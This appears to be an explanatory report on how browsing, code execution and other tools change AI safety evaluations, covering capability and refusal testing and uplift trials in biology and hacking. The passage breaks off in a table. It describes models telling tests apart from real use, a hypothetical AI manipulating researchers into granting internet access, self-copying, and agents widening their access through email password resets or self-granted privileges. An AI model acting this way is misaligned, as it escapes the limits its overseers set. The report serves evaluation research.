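# How internet access and tools change the safety tests an AI model needs

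## Affordances, capabilities and evaluations

Companies that build large AI models test them for safety before release, and often again afterwards. They look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and for bad tendencies, such as complying with requests the model should refuse. Depending on the test, the model may only be able to exchange text, or it may also have a web browser, a place to run programs and the passwords to someone's accounts. Results from one set of conditions can be misleading about another, and this problem grows as developers connect the same models to more tools.

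The same language model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds), can run in two different products. In a chat window, a person types, the model returns text, and nothing further happens unless the person acts on it. A browser agent logged in to the person's email can open web pages, read messages and send new ones. Some findings from thorough tests of the chat window also apply to the agent. If the model could explain in chat how a certain scam works, it can still explain it with a browser attached. But evidence that the model could not do something is much weaker for the agent, since a web search may supply what the model lacked. A model that declined to write a threatening letter when asked in a conversation may also not decline when the request appears halfway through a long task. The chat tests can't show whether the agent deletes the wrong messages,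 because the model had no access to messages in those tests.

### Models, systems and agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI model" to mean a computer program, often produced by automated learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make an application people can use. The chat window and the browser agent are two systems built on the same model. The boundary is not always clear. Some of the technical standards that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes define a model as any "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of a thing or process, which would include a weather chart.

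An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides it into a model, a harness and a scaffold, working in a loop. The model plans and reasons. The harness turns the model's outputs into actions and the results of those actions into new inputs. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model access to particular tools, which are outside programs or services such as a search engine or a calculator. Suppose the user asks the browser agent to forward the plumber's invoice to an accountant. The model writes a request to search the mailbox. The harness runs the search and puts the results in the model's next input. The model then picks a message and requests to open it, and the loop continues until the invoice has been sent or the agent gives up. A program without this loop cannot try something and adjust to the result,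 so it does not count as an agent in this sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" more loosely, for any additional software that helps a model perform certain tasks. The difference matters little in safety testing, because a change to any of this software can change what the agent does.

Agents also receive different input from what a simple test supplies. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) compares the two. A question-and-answer test might tell the model, in a short paragraph, that it works at an AI company and has come across an email announcing its own retirement and replacement. A deployed agent would have to work out the situation from an open document, some office chat, and a folder containing a file on how to update the company's models. The scaffold then converts whatever the agent writes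 into an action, such as sending an email. Relying on a test that collects only answers means assuming that the model would act as it says it would. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) argues that safety properties may not transfer from one deployment configuration to another.

Deployment means putting a system into operational use. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define the deployment environment as the use case combined with the technical and institutional setting, and both matter. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two military systems, one that transliterates archive documents and one used in a targeting system. Only the second is a high-stakes deployment.

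### Affordances and permissions

The word "affordance" comes from the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who first used it in 1966. In 1979 he defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill (quoted in *Affordance as general value function*, 2020). Affordances in this sense depend on both the animal and its surroundings, so a knee-high ledge offers a seat to a person but not to a horse. In AI safety, the word refers more to what a system has available, meaning any resource or opportunity for affecting the world, such as web access, code execution or a bank login. What an affordance offers still depends partly on the system, since a bank login is of little use to one that cannot operate the bank's website.

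A model's ability to use tools is separate from its access to them. The European Union's Code of Practice, which AI companies can voluntarily use to comply with their obligations under the EU's AI Act, makes this distinction. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists the ability to use tools, including operating a computer, as a capability, and access to tools as an affordance. A model can have one without the other, for example if it has access to a browser but uses it poorly. The chapter's glossary adds that one model can exist in many versions, some of which differ in the tools they can use, so a statement about "the model" needs to specify the version.

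Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, which are the authorisations that a system has to use them. A system may have technical access to a social media site and be able to read posts there, but lack permission to publish any. Or it may have permission to publish but no connection to the site. The browser agent could likewise have access to the whole mailbox but permission only to write drafts. How the developer enforces such a limit matters a great deal to a tester. If the email service itself rejects any attempt to send, the agent cannot send email unless it finds another way. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent can still send email, and the limit depends on whether the agent tends to obey.

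### Capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation measures whether a system can do something when testers draw out its best performance. This process, called elicitation, may involve better prompts, more computing time, extra tools or further training. Stix and colleagues describe capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, which may be very different from what it can do in realistic ones. Safety measures can interfere with such a test, so the EU Code has developers give their testers access to the version of the model with the fewest of them. It also has developers provide enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that might artificially lower the score, such as a page failing to load during a hacking exercise.

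Propensity evaluations measure what a system tends to do, including what it refuses, in realistic conditions with ordinary prompts and its usual protections. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues expected these tests to be harder to do well than tests of capability. A tester can demonstrate a dangerous capability by bringing it out once, in any setting, but establishing a tendency requires looking at all settings or a representative sample of them, and the space of possible settings is very large. A browser makes it larger still, since any page on the web may become part of the model's input. Bengio and colleagues also reported in February 2026 that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a tendency measured in an obvious test may not appear outside tests.

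Safeguards also need testing. A safeguard evaluation measures how well a filter, a permission prompt, a monitoring system or a model's trained refusals work, including against people trying to defeat them. Under the EU Code, developers should consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has bypassed or disabled it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. The attacks the Code lists for testing include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safeguards.

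Propensity and safeguard tests both involve refusals. Counting how often a model refuses ordinary harmful requests measures a propensity, while rewording those requests a hundred ways until the model gives in tests a safeguard. The browser agent therefore needs three test set-ups. The capability test runs with the filters off and the best tools available. The propensity test runs on the product as customers get it, and the safeguard test runs on that same product with an attacker trying to defeat its protections. Good results in one test do not make up for missing results in another. Even if a model refuses every harmful request in the propensity test, its full ability is still unknown, and anyone who gets past the refusals can use that ability.

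### Absolute, contextual and reachable capability

Saying that a model "can" do something doesn't specify what equipment it would use. Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research therefore divided capability into three kinds in a November 2023 paper, and a January 2024 preprint keeps the same definitions. The paper proposes a way to audit AI, using definitions and arguments but no experiments. The method starts with a system's effects on the world and works backwards through their causes: the system's behaviour, its affordances, its capabilities and propensities, its training, and eventually the institutions that govern its developer.

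A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, whether or not it can obtain them. The paper's example is a trained model in cold storage, saved on a disk but not loaded. Acting as a chatbot is one of its absolute capabilities, even though it cannot do so now and cannot bring about the conditions that would let it.

A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has in its current environment. A system may have the skills to browse the web, but without an internet connection, browsing is not one of its contextual capabilities.

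Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it is. Here the example is GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers. With a browser it could find a calculator on the web and get the right sum. Six-digit addition was then within its reachable capabilities, though outside its contextual ones. (Current models do such sums unaided, which does not affect the point.)

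The three form nested sets. Write A for the affordances a system has at present, C(A) for its contextual capabilities, R(A) for its reachable capabilities and M for its absolute capabilities. Then

C(A) ⊆ R(A) ⊆ M

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Now let the developer add a browser and take nothing away, so that A grows into a larger set A′. The two inner sets can only grow: C(A) ⊆ C(A′) and R(A) ⊆ R(A′). The outer set M stays as it was, because its definition already allowed for every possible affordance.

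This is why only the positive results from the chat window carried over to the browser agent. A behaviour that testers observed in the chat window belongs to C(A), and therefore to C(A′). One that they did not observe may be missing from C(A) but present in C(A′). It may also have been in C(A) all along, since, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, tests of behaviour can show that a system has a capability but can never conclusively show that it lacks one. They hoped that interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, would eventually overcome this limit, but judged the field to be at a very early stage when they wrote.

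Sharkey and colleagues define a propensity as a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another. Their example is GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, which usually refused to produce harmful content although jailbreaks showed that it could. The definitions do not imply that a system that refuses with one set of tools will also refuse with a larger set. The refusal rate could rise or fall, and evaluators can only find out by measuring it.

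The line between contextual and reachable capabilities is blurry, which matters for anyone testing a system with tools. GPT-4 with a browser got to the online calculator using only an affordance it already had, so one could argue that it could do the sum "right now", given a minute. Whether that is right depends on how long "now" lasts and when a web page counts as a new affordance. In practice, the length of the test determines which kind of capability is measured. A run of a few steps measures something close to contextual capability, while a run of several hours, in which the agent may open accounts and install programs, comes closer to measuring reachable capability. A developer who reports only short runs may have missed many capabilities that the agent could reach in longer ones.

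The other is the claim that affordances leave the outer set, a system's absolute capabilities, unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues treat a system's prompts, and any database from which it retrieves information, as part of the system, so changing them changes its absolute capabilities. They give the example of a model with no skill at cyberattack whose standing instructions include the documentation for attack software. It may learn from the documentation on the spot and become dangerous. But tools usually come with prompts that explain how to use them, so in practice adding a browser both adds an affordance and alters the system. A model with a browser can also fetch the attack documentation itself. Whether it has then reached an old capability or acquired a new one is mostly a matter of terminology. The rule that affordances don't change absolute capabilities holds for an internet connection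 alone, and testers should not rely on it for a whole product update.

### Scrutiny, capability and access

Sharkey and colleagues argue that the level of auditing should rise with both a system's absolute capabilities and its affordances. Their diagram shows the two as independent axes, with the warranted scrutiny increasing along each. Affordances matter because harm comes from what a system does, and it can do only what its affordances allow. A very capable model with no connection to anything has few ways to cause damage. So does a weak model with access to everything, though it may still break things by accident. When a developer turns a chatbot into a browser agent, its affordances increase, so it warrants more scrutiny even though its weights are unchanged.

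The diagram shows that more affordances call for more testing, but it does not show how much more a mailbox calls for, or how to weigh a mailbox against a more capable model. Affordances are also not really a single quantity, since most people would not want the same tests for reading the web as for moving money. The nested sets can rank two deployments only when one has all the affordances of the other and more. If one deployment can run code and the other can send email, neither set contains the other, and somebody has to judge which actions could do more harm.

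Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capability and affordances as independent axes, but they expect that the two may become positively correlated at high levels, for two reasons. First, they imagine a dangerous system that can only exchange text with researchers through a single terminal. Its contextual capabilities are small, but if it is capable enough, it may manipulate the researchers into giving it more affordances, such as internet access. In that case, its reachable capabilities were large from the start. Limiting affordances therefore offers less protection as absolute capability rises. Second, expensive and highly capable systems attract thieves and may also be better able to copy themselves out of the developer's computers. Theft or self-copying would give a system affordances that nobody chose to give it.

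The terminal story was a thought experiment, and Stix and colleagues, writing two years later, still attribute the manipulation of users to "future" advanced systems. But a system can extend its access without manipulating anyone. Stix and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own level of privilege. The browser agent could extend its access through email. Many websites let users reset a forgotten password by email, so an agent that controls a mailbox may be able to get into accounts that its user never meant to share. A list of the tools that the developer switched on would show only one email account, but the agent may also be able to reach the user's shopping, storage and social media accounts.

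### What the framework counts as an affordance

Sharkey and colleagues use the word "affordances" broadly, for four groups of factors. The least obvious is how widely a system is distributed, meaning how many people interact with it and how far others have built it into their own software. Although users are not tools in the ordinary sense, they act on what a system tells them and can supply it with scaffolding that its developer never tried. If a system can explain how to build a biological weapon, publishing its weights for anyone to download gives that ability to people who would use it. Leaks and theft also widen distribution. Sharkey and colleagues propose staged release, first to trusted testers and later to the public, so that testers can estimate absolute capability before the affordances become very large.

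Interfaces and scaffolding are closer to what most people would expect an affordance to be. An interface may be a robot arm, a code interpreter, a connection to another model, or a monitor together with the person looking at it, so even a chat window counts as one. Sharkey and colleagues noted in 2023 that systems were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolding, and predicted that slightly more capable ones would gain a great deal from it. Agents did improve quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported that, in the year to February 2026, the programming tasks agents could reliably complete went from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. The work agents can manage has kept growing since.

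How developers train a model also matters. In offline training, the model learns from a fixed dataset. Its outputs affect almost nothing, and during training its contextual capabilities amount to predicting the next piece of data, even if its absolute capabilities are growing. In online training, the model learns from data that its own actions generate. If it acts in the real world, for example by talking with people, it has real affordances before its release.

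Guardrails remove affordances. Some filter a system's inputs or outputs. Others require an agent to ask a person before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself. On this view, switching off a guardrail is the same sort of change as adding a tool, and Sharkey and colleagues want an audit before either. The classification separates safeguards that are usually grouped together. A filter outside the model limits affordances, whereas a trained habit of refusing is a propensity, so replacing one with the other changes both the system's affordances and its propensities.

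Earlier auditing frameworks, including that of Shevlane and colleagues, emphasized the distinction between training and deployment. Sharkey and colleagues keep this distinction but treat it as secondary. They argue that it matters for risk only because it imperfectly tracks a system's affordances, which are the more direct cause of harm. A developer could give a model in training unrestricted internet access or full control of a supercomputing cluster, which would be dangerous long before release. Deployment also varies in degree, from access for a few vetted researchers to weights that anyone can copy. The chat window and the browser agent are both deployed, so a developer who tested only at release would not test again when the chat window gained a browser and a mailbox.

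## How web access and tools add to dangerous capabilities

Adding a tool to a system can only increase what it can do, but the size of the increase varies. A browser may make no difference to one harmful project but supply the one thing missing from another. Projects that could do serious damage, such as making a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network, usually have several stages that require different knowledge and skills, and a person has to complete all of them. How much a tool adds therefore depends on which stages it helps with and how likely the person was to fail at those stages without it.

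### Harmful projects as chains of steps

Take a project with five steps. Somebody working without AI has a 0.9 chance of getting through the first step, and chances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 at the others. If the steps are independent of each other, the chance of completing the whole project is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.025

or about one in forty. A tool that raises the fourth step to 0.6 brings the total to about 0.15, six times as much. A tool that makes the first step a certainty brings it only to 0.028, which adds a ninth. Even a system that perfected every step except the fourth would leave the total at 0.1, less than the single improvement to the fourth step achieves.

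Averaging scores across the five steps can hide how much a tool helps. Suppose one tool raises the chance of completing the third step from 0.5 to 1, and another raises the fourth from 0.1 to 0.6. Both raise the average by the same amount, so a benchmark that reports the average will rate them as equal. But the first tool doubles the chance of finishing the project, and the second multiplies it by six.

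The multiplication is exact when each number is the chance of passing a step for somebody who has already passed the earlier ones. Testers rarely have such numbers. They usually measure each step separately, and multiplying those results is only correct if success at one step is unrelated to success at the others, which is often untrue. Suppose half of all people have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have 10%. The average at each step is 50%, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the skilled half finish the project 59% of the time and the other half almost never do, so the true figure for the whole group is close to 30%.

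Testing each step separately can also overstate the chance of completing the whole task. An error in the second step may go unnoticed until it ruins the fourth, and a tester who supplies flawless materials at the start of each step will never see that happen. People can also repeat a step that failed. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of success at the fourth step from 0.1 to 0.65, but someone who lacks a crucial piece of knowledge will fail the tenth attempt for the same reason as the first. A tool also seldom affects only one step. If it raises the chance of success at each of the five steps by a tenth, the overall chance rises by 61%, though none of the five improvements would look alarming alone.

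### What each tool supplies

Search gives a model facts it did not learn in training because they were too new or too specialised. A model released in September may have no information about a software flaw published in August. Search also turns up facts about particular people and places. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes one case from the company's safety testing. An outside tester used deep research, a version of the o3 model that browses the web and writes reports, to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. Search helps least where the model already has the facts but can't combine them, or where the work requires manual skill.

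Code execution lets a model calculate an answer instead of estimating it, and check its own work. A model limited to chat cannot test an attack program it writes, but one that can execute code can run the program, read the error message and try again. It can also use specialist software, for example to analyse DNA. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that the chat models its participants consulted frequently gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for a task that depended on both. It noted that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors.

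Code can also operate equipment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example in a footnote. Another research group had given an agent internet access, code execution, hardware manuals and remote control of an automated laboratory. In some cases the agent was willing to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. With a remote laboratory, an agent can carry out manual steps that a chatbot could only describe.

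Memory and long runs let an AI system persist after a failure. A system that keeps notes and works for days can drop a failed approach and try another, where a short conversation would have ended. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in people working with AI. Novices had up to 13 hours to work on hard biology problems. Those with AI help kept improving their scores on most of the test sets, while the scores of those with only the web hardly moved.

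Running many copies of an agent in parallel adds scale. A break-in method that works on one target in a thousand becomes worth using if the copies can cheaply try ten thousand. Copies can also make repeated attempts at a single target. In OpenAI's tests on professional-level hacking exercises, deep research with browsing succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of twelve attempts would succeed almost 99% of the time. OpenAI measured 70%, presumably because the model solved some exercises often and others hardly ever. In hacking exercises, it is also clear at once whether an attempt has worked, whereas laboratory results are slow and ambiguous, so somebody still has to pick out the one good attempt from the twelve.

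### The same model with and without browsing

OpenAI ran many of its tests of deep research twice, once with browsing and once without. To test hacking, it used more than 100 public capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and common attack tools both times, and an exercise counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The figures below are for the version that OpenAI released.

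| Test | Tasks | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, high-school level | over 100 across the three levels | 82% | 92% |
| Hacking, college level | | 55% | 91% |
| Hacking, professional level | | 47% | 70% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 1,520 | 87% | 90% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | 108 | 27% | 28% |
| Machine-learning interview, multiple choice | 97 | 76% | 78% |
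| Repairing real software | 477 | 68% | 68% |
| Machine-learning competitions | 75 | 11% | 11% |

OpenAI concluded that browsing may not have meaningfully improved its model's hacking ability, although it appeared to help greatly with hacking and hardly at all with anything else. In many of the hacking runs, the model had found published solutions or hints for the exercise it was attempting. When OpenAI removed those runs and compared single attempts, the success rate with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39% on the college-level exercises and from 29.6% to 17.7% on the professional ones. These lower rates were within the margin of error of the rates without browsing.

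That result is good evidence that web access did not make this model better at hacking unfamiliar systems, but weak evidence about systems with known flaws. Many real computers run software with such flaws, and instructions for exploiting them are online, so a model that finds and applies those instructions has done what an attacker wants. Removing the runs in which searching helped most also biases the comparison against browsing.

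Unpublished biology questions give a cleaner measurement. One set covered practical knowledge that people in the field learn from colleagues or from their own failed experiments. The two scores on that set were 68% and 72%, and OpenAI attributed the difference to browsing. Browsing also helped on 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, where the model found useful background online. It made almost no difference on the 108 faulty protocols, which came from a published set. The model stayed far below the median PhD scientist's 42% on those, evidently for reasons other than a lack of web access.

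o3 did better on plain factual questions when it could browse. In its later system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that can always browse, OpenAI reported that o3 with browsing answered 95.4% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 96.6% on PersonQA, which asks about people. Both scores were higher than those in o3's own card, which OpenAI had obtained without browsing. ChatGPT agent scored slightly lower than o3 on both tests, though on SimpleQA its more thorough research sometimes turned up possible flaws in the grading. Taken together, the results suggest that browsing helped these models most when they lacked a single fact, and helped little when the task required long, skilled work.

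These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may get more out of the same web pages. OpenAI also warned that its scores were probably lower bounds, since better scaffolding or longer runs could raise them. Developers' judgements about the models themselves have become more serious. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to cause harm with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that this model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

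The second threshold follows the logic of the chain, since Anthropic chose it by asking which resource is scarcest. But both judgements concern overall ability and do not separate what the model knows from what its tools add. To find out whether a browser or a code interpreter would push the model over the threshold, a developer would need to run the same tests with and without the tool, as OpenAI did.

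### What people can already do with the web

One objection is that a model that can only find public pages may add little, since its user could have found them too. OpenAI's hacking results lend this some support, because most of what browsing added was other people's published solutions. A test showing that an agent can produce a dangerous document therefore doesn't establish that the agent makes anyone more dangerous.

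The important measure is uplift, or how much better people do with the AI system than with what they already had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the term's most common usage as a change in human capability or performance that comes from access to AI. The guidelines do not use "uplift study" as a main term because it doesn't specify a study's design or the quantity the study estimates.

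Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to calculate the added risk. It is the risk with the AI system deployed minus the risk that exists without it. They estimate each with two curves. One gives a novice's chance of success after spending a certain amount of time on an attempt, and the other describes how much time novices are willing to spend. Write f(t) for the share of would-be attackers who stop after time t, and s₀(t) and s₁(t) for their chances of having succeeded by then, without and with the AI system. The added chance of success for an average attacker is then

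Σ f(t) × [s₁(t) − s₀(t)]

where the sum runs over all the lengths of time that people are willing to spend.

An AI system can increase the number of successful attacks just by finding public web pages faster, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 90 out of 100 would-be attackers give up after a month and the other ten keep going for a year. With the web alone, 1% succeed within a month and 10% within a year, so on average about 1.9 of the 100 succeed. Suppose an AI system then helps them find the same pages faster, which raises the chance of success within a month to 5% and leaves the chance within a year at 10%. The average number of successes rises to 5.5, nearly three times as many, although the system makes nothing possible that was impossible with the web alone.

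The objection is therefore strong when the likely attackers are patient experts, who would have found the pages anyway, but much weaker when they are people who would have given up or not known what to search for. Anthropic has also used a stricter standard, under which uplift means providing something a person could not get anywhere else. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 could provide even this kind of uplift to a malicious actor in biology. If so, the objection no longer applies to the strongest models in that field, though it may still apply to weaker ones.

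### Trials with a web-only control group

An uplift trial tests the objection that people could do just as well with the web alone. Researchers divide people into two groups, ideally at random, and give one group AI models and the other only the web. If the AI group does better, the internet alone cannot explain the difference.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. The control group could use search engines, online textbooks, YouTube and forums (without posting), but firewalls blocked AI tools. The other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone, without protocols, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from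 its genetic sequence.

The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the web group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the web group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters or having more than doubled it.

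So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect (about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success). Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming success rates of 18.8% with the web and 40.4% with AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) forecast rates of 12% and 27%.

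Partial progress was more informative. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the web group completed the step. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that the AI group was 1.42 times as likely as the web group to succeed at a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

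The chain of steps helps explain why AI improved so many steps without raising the number of people who finished. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the web group. The web group's high success rate left limited room for improvement. Far fewer participants completed the DNA assembly and virus production steps, and on the DNA task, the AI group was no more likely to request the right materials because of the models' mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video, unlike text, can show how to handle a sample.

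Written tests had suggested a more dramatic result. In a personal commentary for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial recalled that o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Unlike the trial, those questions didn't measure what beginners could do with the model's knowledge at a laboratory bench.

On computer-based tasks, models of the same generation made a much bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which required programming. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI models and using only the web, and 47 people with technical backgrounds worked under one condition or the other. With AI, participants' odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose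 from about 5% to a little over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% with only the web, while experts with the web scored 22.2%.

On one of the eight test sets, a long virology design task, the web group scored higher than the AI group (58.2% versus 53.4%), though the difference was not meaningful. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper for the task, and they suspect that this removed the AI group's advantage because nobody needed to find the paper. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on such tasks comes from locating the right document. The task had other problems, including an instruction that the researchers accidentally left out, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

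*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests, based on the two trials, that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That seems likely, although the trials differed in their participants, tasks and measures of success. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Both trials recruited beginners, so neither could settle this.

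A third trial, reported by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether an unreleased model at Amazon helped people plan attacks. The 527 participants, who had little or no relevant training, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Controls had an ordinary search engine. Some participants used the model from the start, while others first wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with its help the next day. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI then rated each step and the chance that the whole plan would succeed. Rating the whole plan directly avoids assuming that the steps succeed or fail independently, but it relies on the experts' judgement, since nobody carried out the plans.

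Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts judged that 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the area, contained instruction as good as an expert's. A model can evidently write at an expert's level without making its users' plans much more likely to work than those of people with a search engine. Amazon then gave the model more safety training and updated its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

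Some trials use another model as the baseline instead of the web. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which twenty novices planned the reconstruction of a virus using either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, a model from another developer. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift. A comparison between two models cannot support that conclusion by itself, because both could have helped a great deal and to the same extent. Ruling that out requires a group with only the web, or an absolute standard for judging the plans.

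A rival model is still a sensible baseline for a narrower question. If people can already use Kimi K3, comparing Beam with it estimates how much worse things would get if Reflection released Beam as well. But the baseline rises with every release. If six models in a row each improve an attacker's chances by a fifth over the last, together they will roughly triple those chances, though each comparison will show only a small change. Comparison with a web-only group would show the whole increase. Using both baselines would answer both questions but require more participants.

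### What a test without tools can show

As with other capability tests, a positive result from an uplift trial of a plain chat model carries over to a version with tools, but a null result may not. If everyone in the trial had the web, a null result offers some reassurance about adding search, because participants could already look things up and paste them into the chat. But a person with a browser is a poor substitute for the other tools. Few people will run thousands of calculations by hand for a chatbot or work on a problem through the night, and nobody can work on fifty tasks at once. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the effect of additional scaffolding and tools.

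When novices do no better with a model's help, the reason may also be their own lack of skill more than the model's limits. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often beat people using models. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. Participants seem to have asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers. An agent with tools can do more of the work itself, so a user's lack of skill may no longer be the main limit. It may remain the main limit for longer in physical work, where somebody still has to handle the samples.

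Another common comparison is between a model's score without tools and the scores of experts who had web access. If the model scores higher, a lack of knowledge is probably not what limits it, though the laboratory trial shows that such a model may still do little to help a beginner. If it scores lower, the result is weak evidence of how the same model would perform with a browser and a code interpreter, because the gap may come from a missing fact that a single search would supply or from a weakness in reasoning that no search would fix.

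To measure what tools add to the danger from human misuse, a trial would need one group with only the web, one with the web and a chat model, and one with the web and the same model with its tools. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues had the third group. Such a trial would be expensive. If about 5% of people finish a task, reliably detecting a rise to 10% takes roughly 430 participants per group, by the standard formula for comparing two percentages. It would cost far less to test the model alone, with and without its tools, on the steps where people most often fail, but this can't show whether a person would know how to use the results.

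## How tools change what a model refuses

The harm a capable model causes also depends on whether it agrees to help. Developers commonly check this by sending a list of harmful requests in a chat window and counting the refusals. Attaching tools changes several things that could affect the refusal rate. Developers describe the tools in the model's standing instructions (its system prompt) and often urge the model to use them. The model's input now includes pages and files that nobody reviewed. It can also comply with a harmful request by making a tool call, without writing a harmful sentence.

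Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Beyond Text* that developers overwhelmingly train and test refusals on text. A model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" may still carry out a harmful request through its tool calls. This can happen without an attacker. In most of the experiments below, a user asks directly for something harmful, and nobody has hidden instructions in the material the model reads.

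### Refusal rates before and after adding search

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each ran as a plain chat model, as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and as an agent that could search the open web. The agents decided whether to search. The requests came from four public test sets: BBQ and part of AIR-Bench 2024, which invite prejudiced answers, and XSTest and SafeArena, which contain harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests refused, averaged over the five models.

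| Test set | No search | Wikipedia | Open web | Open web with safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90% | 70% | 63% | 76% |
| AIR-Bench (bias) | 75% | 53% | 52% | 58% |
| XSTest | 97% | 80% | 78% | 86% |
| SafeArena | 84% | 63% | 61% | 70% |

The safety prompts instructed the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. They recovered between a quarter and a half of the lost refusals. Yu and colleagues tested copies of the open models that other developers had altered to remove the internal mechanism for refusing. These copies usually refused the fewest harmful requests. But on BBQ, the altered Llama model refused 74% of requests, while the unaltered one with web search refused 46%.

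A single retrieved document caused most of the drop in refusals. When Yu and colleagues let the Llama agent fetch ten documents in each of four rounds, refusals fell only slightly further, and better search queries did not lower them more. But the agents, unlike the plain chat models, were also told to search, fetch and summarise. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reading a page from that of being told to work as a research assistant, and Yu and colleagues suggest that both may contribute.

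### The same page, delivered in different ways

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied the parts of this process separately, in a set of experiments called AgentREVEAL. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and collected 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters responded to the requests under four conditions. Three of the conditions included a web page, and the researchers used saved copies so that the text was identical in all three. GPT-4o scored every response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full help with the harmful request).

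| Condition | What happens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
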